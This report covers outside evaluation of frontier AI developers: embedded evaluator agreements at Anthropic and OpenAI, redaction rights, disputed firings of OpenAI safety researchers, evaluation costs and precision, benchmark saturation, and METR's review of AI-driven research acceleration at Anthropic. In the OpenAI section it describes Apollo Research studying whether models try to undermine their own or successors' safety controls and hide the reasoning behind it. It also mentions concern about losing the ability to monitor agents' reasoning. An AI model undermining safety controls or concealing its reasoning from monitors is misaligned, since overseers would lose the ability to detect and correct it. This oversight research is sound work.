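On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis, with desks, laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessment staff. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also provide "employee-like access". These "embedded evaluators" could follow training as it happened, look into unexpected findings and question the people responsible.

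Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced plans for testing by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Publication rights were the hardest part of the negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried about trade secrets, but the same information can be important for judging a model's risks. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

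On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic is wary of sharing the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will consider doing so when the stakes justify it. The METR team also has to keep its work from other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

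These terms are much stronger than those for Anthropic's other partners. It is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.
- The top tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access.

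SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after that review, but for now readers can't be sure that a critical finding would become public.

The companies also choose their own evaluators, which could favour people who share their view of the risks. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified people is small and that many move in the same professional and social circles as the developers' staff. Excluding everyone with these connections would leave very few candidates, so disclosure rules and a waiting period before changing jobs are probably more realistic. Who pays the evaluators also affects their independence.

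### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation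 of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Wang warned that remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply at length. The company says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a serious breach beyond what they had described in their public letter. It denies that raising safety concerns played any part in the firings. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations and repeated its promise to bring in outside assessors.

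Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. A company must be able to enforce its confidentiality rules, including against people whose views it finds awkward, and the researchers could have broken a rule even if they acted in good faith. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a fair response. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds that most outside commentators believe the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's past conduct. Their reaction shows how little they trust the company, but it isn't evidence about what the three researchers did.

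Evaluators can lose information whoever is right, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to tell METR are safest telling it very little. Clear written rules would help. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would work inside the company.

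According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, which may be the first time outside evaluators have had near white-box access to a leading closed model. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

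Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth assessment in more detail. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. They will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Four months is far longer than the 20 business days in the EU Code, but this assessment has much more to cover than a typical pre-release test.

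Critics don't think the arrangement amounts to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

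The published terms support the critics on this point, because they are narrower than both Altman's promise and METR's terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar view but still welcomes the plan, because the four organisations are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

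Apollo has fairly strong rights to publish. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess.

The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need either logs to prove it or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. This protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI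 declined to confirm something, which would warn readers that the report was incomplete. Employees also have to be willing to speak, and the October dismissals may have made some of them more cautious.

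## What independent testing costs

An evaluator with full access and plenty of time still needs money. The tokens a model reads and writes are only part of the bill, and on some tests they aren't the largest part. Most of the prices below come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and the set-up time comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025).

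| Part of the bill | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One agent using o3 on GAIA, a set of research questions | $2,828 |
| Repeated runs | Nine models on nine benchmarks, run eight times instead of once | about $320,000 instead of $40,000 |
| Task environments | Hardware for 75 machine-learning contests on MLE-Bench, 24 hours each | $2,700 |
| Human baselines | 71 expert attempts of up to 8 hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | up to $28,400 at $50 an hour |
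| Graders | A model marking attempts to replicate 20 papers on PaperBench | $1,320 with o3-mini, about $16,600 with o1 |
| Engineering | Setting up one agent benchmark | about a week of one person's work |

METR pays people who attempt its tasks at least $50 an hour, and specialists in AI research may well charge more. Even at that rate, the human attempts on RE-Bench could cost over 30 times as much as the hardware for a model to attempt the benchmark once. But testers can reuse a human baseline for every later model, while they have to buy new tokens for each one.

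Testers also have to pay for grading each time they test a new model. PaperBench breaks its papers into a total of 8,316 small criteria, so a model can do the grading. Other work can only be judged by people. Thirty mathematicians refereed First Proof, for example, and a tester needs similar experts for every new model.

Engineering time is easy to underestimate because things keep breaking. Kapoor and colleagues had to repair several scaffolds after OpenAI removed a setting from its API. They also had to discard a set of customer service runs they had paid for, after discovering that the scaffold's worked examples came from the benchmark itself.

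### Why reasoning models cost more to test

In 2025 the ranking company Artificial Analysis disclosed what it spent to run seven popular benchmarks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that testing cost $2,767 for o1, $1,485 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $109 for GPT-4o, a conventional model. The company spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 others, so the average reasoning model cost at least 14 times as much to test as the average of the others.

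Most of o1's bill came from the length of its answers. It produced more than 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis' *o1* lists a price of $60 per million output tokens, so these tokens cost about $2,640, or 95% of the total. The rest of the cost gap between the two models came mainly from o1's higher price per token.

By April 2026, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index included long agent tasks as well as questions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts the cost of running the whole index at about $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. GPT-5.5 at medium effort got the same score for about $1,200, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for about $900. Testers who want to measure each model's best performance still have to pay for the expensive settings.

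In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. At maximum effort, Astra generated about 27,000 tokens per task, which comes to $1.35 at its list price of $50 per million. The remaining $1.91, more than half the total, was presumably mostly for input, since an agent rereads its growing history at each step.

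Reasoning models also need more runs. Each effort setting can give a different score, so Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5 at five settings. Results on long tasks can also vary between attempts, because an early choice affects everything that follows, and a tester who runs each task once can miss this unreliability. Hugging Face cites a customer service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs.

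### A leaderboard for $40,000

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows what a university-led project could afford in 2025. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The team spread the runs across hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time from weeks to hours.

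The cost of an evaluation varied by benchmark, averaging $13 on ScienceAgentBench, where agents analyse data, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. Cost often limits what outsiders learn in this way, and here it left the leaderboard without a result for the most expensive model on the most expensive benchmark.

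Spending more did not reliably bring better results. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with a different scaffold scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the scaffold, but the models also differed, so the scaffold may account for only part of the ninefold difference in cost.

Government testers can run much larger experiments. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI planned 23,880 runs for their main experiment, about as many as the leaderboard had. The leaderboard's runs used 2.5 billion tokens, whereas AISI's token limits allowed up to about 329 billion. Actual use was probably much lower, because runs could end early, but few university groups could commit to paying for even a fraction of that maximum.

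### What precision costs

The budget also determines how precise a result can be. If a model has a true success rate p and attempts n independent tasks once each, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 50% on 100 tasks, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way, so the score is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

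Artificial Analysis puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on its coding-agent tests at $7.09 per task. At that price, a tester would pay:

| Test | Margin of error for each score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one scaffold | ±9.8 points | $709 |
| 400 tasks, one scaffold | ±4.9 points | $2,836 |
| 400 tasks, two scaffolds | ±4.9 points | $5,672 |
| 400 tasks, two scaffolds, ten times the tokens | ±4.9 points | $56,720 |

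The last row assumes that the model uses ten times as many tokens on every task. Raising the token limit tenfold would usually cost less than that, since the model would still finish some tasks before reaching it.

Comparing the two scaffolds is harder than measuring either one, because errors in both scores affect the difference. If the tester uses a separate set of 400 tasks for each scaffold, the difference has a margin of error of 6.9 points. Reducing that to 4.9 points would take 800 tasks per scaffold and cost $11,344 in total. Giving both scaffolds the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because a difficult task then lowers both scores.

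Running the same 100 tasks four times also costs $2,836, but it gives a less precise estimate of how the model would do on other tasks than running 400 different tasks once. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did near its time horizon. Four runs of 100 tasks would then give a margin of error of 8.5 points, and even unlimited reruns would reduce it only to 8.0. The remaining error comes from the choice of tasks, since another 100 might have included more easy ones. Reruns are useful if the tester wants to know how the model does on those particular 100 tasks, for which four runs give a margin of 2.8 points. A more precise estimate for other work requires new tasks, which someone has to write and check.

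Testers can save money by running fewer, carefully chosen tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. One group replaced 14,000 questions with 100 and introduced an error of only about 2%. For agents, the best method so far keeps tasks that earlier systems solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The most expensive test in the table would still cost at least $16,000.

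Testers could also save money by sharing more of their data. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a percentage score, which others can't build on. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of their runs, so others can look for new kinds of failure without paying for the runs again.

### Why tests get dearer while models get cheaper

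*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

The falling price and the rising cost that Gundlach and colleagues report can both be true because they measure different things. A note from METR (2026) separates the spending needed to reach a fixed score from the score a model gets for a fixed amount of spending. The falling price is for a fixed score, the first of these measures, while the rising cost is for whichever model holds the record, so the score rises too. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but setting a new record takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the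 old one.

The evidence for falling prices is good for two of the three benchmarks. On GPQA, the science test, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified the estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price might have risen. The evidence for rising costs is weaker, because only five to seven models on each benchmark had set records.

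Part of the apparent progress came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, GPQA scores improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and coding tests, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved models in those areas without making each answer more expensive.

The newest models still cost more to run, but the gap is smaller per task than per token. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra uses fewer tokens, so it costs about 60% more per task at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis.

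### Testing an ability before it becomes cheap

Cottier (2025) warns in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that if nobody pays for costly tests of the best reasoning models, society may learn about a new ability only when many people can already afford to use it. Reasoning models do better when people spend more on running them, so finding out what the best ones can do is expensive, perhaps millions of dollars a year. But once a model has an ability, the price of using it falls quickly.

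His cost estimate is reasonable. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, and with ten times the tokens it could cost $3.2 million. Epoch AI's attempts at the Erdős problems used more than $220,000 of computation, mostly on one model. Major models now come out every few weeks, so running a few tests of this size on each would soon cost millions.

More spending brings out more ability on some tasks, such as hacking and research mathematics, but not on all. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models tested are old, and the higher setting for Anthropic's allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so this is weak evidence about million-token budgets. It is still a good reason to try a small increase before paying for a very large one.

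How soon an ability becomes cheap is the least certain part of the argument. Cottier estimated that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures, partly because they priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens, and newer models use more tokens. Their measure is better here because users pay for the whole task. For the highest-scoring models on GPQA, they found that prices fell 31-fold a year.

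Suppose a task costs $1,000 today and becomes widely affordable at $10:

| Annual fall in price | Time until the task costs $10 |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2 years 10 months |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 31-fold | 1 year 4 months |
| 900-fold | 8 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, an early test would be worthwhile for an ability that takes years to defend against. At the fastest rate, a test that took several months to design and run would use up much of the warning time it was meant to provide.

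Even when an ability is cheap to use, a company can limit its spread by refusing dangerous requests or restricting who may use the model. It loses that control when comparable models have open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025 open models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, though closed models still had the highest scores.

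Testers could save money by running small tests and extrapolating. That works if success rises steadily with spending, as it did in AISI's cyber tests. It works less well when a new model solves problems that its predecessor could not have solved at any realistic price, and METR's note gives some reason to think this is typical. A sensible compromise is to run cheap tests on every model and save the large budgets for dangerous abilities where scores are still rising when the cheap test ends. Waiting a year would cut the token bill by more, but wouldn't make human baselines or expert graders cheaper.

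### Who pays the evaluators

AI companies often give outside testers free tokens. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits for testing its models. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Several companies also provided free access for METR's general research, when it was not evaluating a particular model. A company that disliked a report could stop providing this access. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, counts free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

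How much that threat matters depends on the size of the test. Running each of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite six times makes 1,368 runs, which would cost about $9,700 at Astra's $7.09 per task. METR's longest tasks surely cost more than $7.09 each, but an organisation with tens of millions of dollars could afford even ten times the total. Free tokens matter more for tests with very large budgets and for small academic groups. METR would still depend on the company's goodwill for early access to an unreleased model, which money can't buy.

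Philanthropy pays for most of the non-profits' work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, from a $38 million grant shared with the research organisation RAND. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR's income has clearly grown a lot, although the two figures aren't quite comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. The 2024 announcement alone, for example, was for more than METR received that year.

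This money makes it easier to publish bad news about a developer, but evaluators can come to depend on a few donors instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The same funder had given $600,000 for computation in July, enough for about 210 of the $2,836 tests above but only ten of the $56,720 ones. Donors can influence which risks evaluators study, even if they never comment on a result. Donations from AI company staff create a more direct conflict of interest. METR used to accept donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding, but it now refuses them.

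Public institutes such as AISI can pay for large experiments without asking a developer or donor for money, but their budgets depend on politicians, who may want to attract AI developers to their country. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that political changes and government salary caps can weaken a public body, and salaries matter when AI companies are hiring the same people. Private evaluators also receive public money. AISI helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

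Paid contracts create the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded testing, though it says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor paid this way has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business. METR, by contrast, took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

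Commercial testers can raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Investors don't share a developer's interest in a good score, but they want the business to grow, and AI companies may be among its most valuable customers or partners.

Kalkar and colleagues compare evaluations paid for by AI companies to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose independent administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. American drug companies already pay fees that support government review of their products, without choosing the reviewer.

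This would remove the main reason to please a client, and the companies that profit from the models would still pay. It would require a law, since a voluntary fund lasts only as long as companies keep paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, has a legally separate trust that started with $130 million. The trust protects board members from pressure over individual decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up.

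## How quickly test results go out of date

A test result stays true of the model tested, but newer models can quickly make it a poor guide to what the best AI can do. Evaluators have some control over how fast they work, but not over how fast developers improve their models.

### How long recent benchmarks lasted

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. Roughly 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the leading models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

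| Benchmark | Score near launch | Later best scores | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 31% (January 2026), 88% (June 2026) | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026) | 62.7% |

A benchmark also separates models poorly when they all fail it, so Tier 4 was useful for less than the full 14 months. Most of the rise came between January and June 2026, though Epoch's corrections to the problems explain part of that rise. A team that spent those months studying why models failed Tier 4 would have published just as a new model solved most of the problems.

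Models can still improve their scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Astra's score with the Provider Adapter harness is already near-perfect, so anyone who prefers that harness needs a new test.

Faulty tasks can make a benchmark useless before high scores do. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified and then on its suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in the first seven months of 2026.

A saturated benchmark can still measure smaller and cheaper models that fail much of it, but it can't show how far the best models exceed it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on a replacement test can't extend the old trend, and that progress on one test is a poor predictor of progress on another. In 2013 someone could have extrapolated speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have used them to predict that reading comprehension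 would improve rapidly after 2016.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this problem by putting scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch's statistical method gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

METR uses the same S-shaped curve for time horizons, but it measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores. On Epoch's curve, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope s is 0.2, a model ten points below that level should score about 12%, and a model ten points above it should score about 88%.

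Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model scored 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while a new model took only the hard test and scored 60%. The old model's scores show how much harder the hard test is. If scores on both tests rise equally steeply with ability, the new model would have scored about 99% on the easy one.

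The index can therefore keep rising after individual tests saturate, which makes it possible to check whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted several curves to data from 2023 onwards. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

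A point on the index has no everyday meaning, and you can't tell from a higher score which new things a model can do. Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index. When most of those benchmarks are saturated, the best model's position depends on a few hard tests, so an error in one of them matters more.

### How far models move during a test

Suppose the ability of the best models doubles every d months, and a test takes T months to design, run and publish. By the time the results appear, the best models have improved by a factor of:

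2^(T/d)

Faisal reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, over a three-month test. The table also uses METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months.

| Work | Time taken | Factor if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's routine time-horizon measurement | 2 weeks | 1.1 | 1.05 |
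| The EU Code's usual testing period | 20 business days | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A new test made quickly | 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| The biology trial, from first session to publication | 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| A year-long study | 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |

These figures assume that the tested model was among the best when work began and that the doubling time stays constant. "Ability" here means time horizon on mostly software tasks, so the factors may not apply to laboratory biology. Progress also comes in steps, so a result may stay current for months if testing starts the week after a major release, but only for a few days if it finishes the week before one.

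On Claude Opus 4.5's curve, each doubling of the time horizon raises the odds of completing a given task by about half, so a tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a model ten times as likely to succeed. Suppose today's best model completes a task 20% of the time. With the faster doubling time and the same slope, the best model would complete it about 26% of the time three months later and about half the time after a year. With the slower doubling time, it would succeed about a third of the time after a year. For such a task, a three-month-old success rate is still a fair guide to what the best model can do, but a year-old failure is not.

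### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders usually estimate the speed of progress from models the public can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also draws on models that Anthropic had not released. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

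METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It therefore relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores without running the models to check them.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

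Their main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

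Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement and cast doubt on the 1.9 figure. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the comparison with other companies less reliable.

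Including unreleased models noticeably changed the estimate of acceleration. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its larger Mythos models and otherwise progressed at the old pace. The later models make that explanation less plausible.

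A jump could still explain part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well. This is weaker evidence than METR's analysis because it was an informal fit to a few points. The difference matters for forecasting because a steeper trend might continue, but a jump from moving to a larger model may not happen again.

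| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 after the jump |

METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence it could not publish. Without that evidence, a careful reader could conclude that Anthropic's progress had probably sped up, but would have little reason to choose 2 over 1.4.

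### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it progress would be running at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest of these.

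Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They gave these estimates in informal Slack polls by voting with emoji. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the 12-fold figure was double the gain they had claimed with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

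Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company might be moving only about twice as fast. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. Improving the model would then take about 54% of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Employees might also use the time they save to try ideas that don't work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them.

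AI still helped mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs that this might change. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

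### What Anthropic told the public

In August, before METR had finished, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

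METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

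Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is below 2. But readers couldn't tell that the estimate was so close to 2, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be above 2. With this much uncertainty, reporting the estimate and its range would have been more honest than saying which side of 2 it fell on.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later, or about one doubling at the faster rate. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models, so the low-risk finding did not cover its newest ones.

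An earlier review had the same problem. In May, METR (2026) examined the claims in Anthropic's February risk report about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, the staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because more evidence about Opus 4.6 had appeared since the model's release. The delay made the verdict more reliable but less useful, because Anthropic already had a more capable model by then.

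### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, a much broader right than it has under the October agreement for METR's embedded team. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The public version includes the AECI trend, so outsiders could redraw the chart. But it omits key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the acceleration, or its finding that there was no serious bottleneck. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how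 to interpret much of the unpublished evidence.

Bot Mutiny describes other limits that METR disclosed. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computation between improving capabilities and working on safety. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

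Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the downsides, and he promised it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

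The safety argument is somewhat convincing, since a list of the most effective research methods would be useful to any competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was removed for each reason. Another group of evaluators with access to the full report could check METR's reasoning without making the methods public.

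### Unreleased and open-weight models

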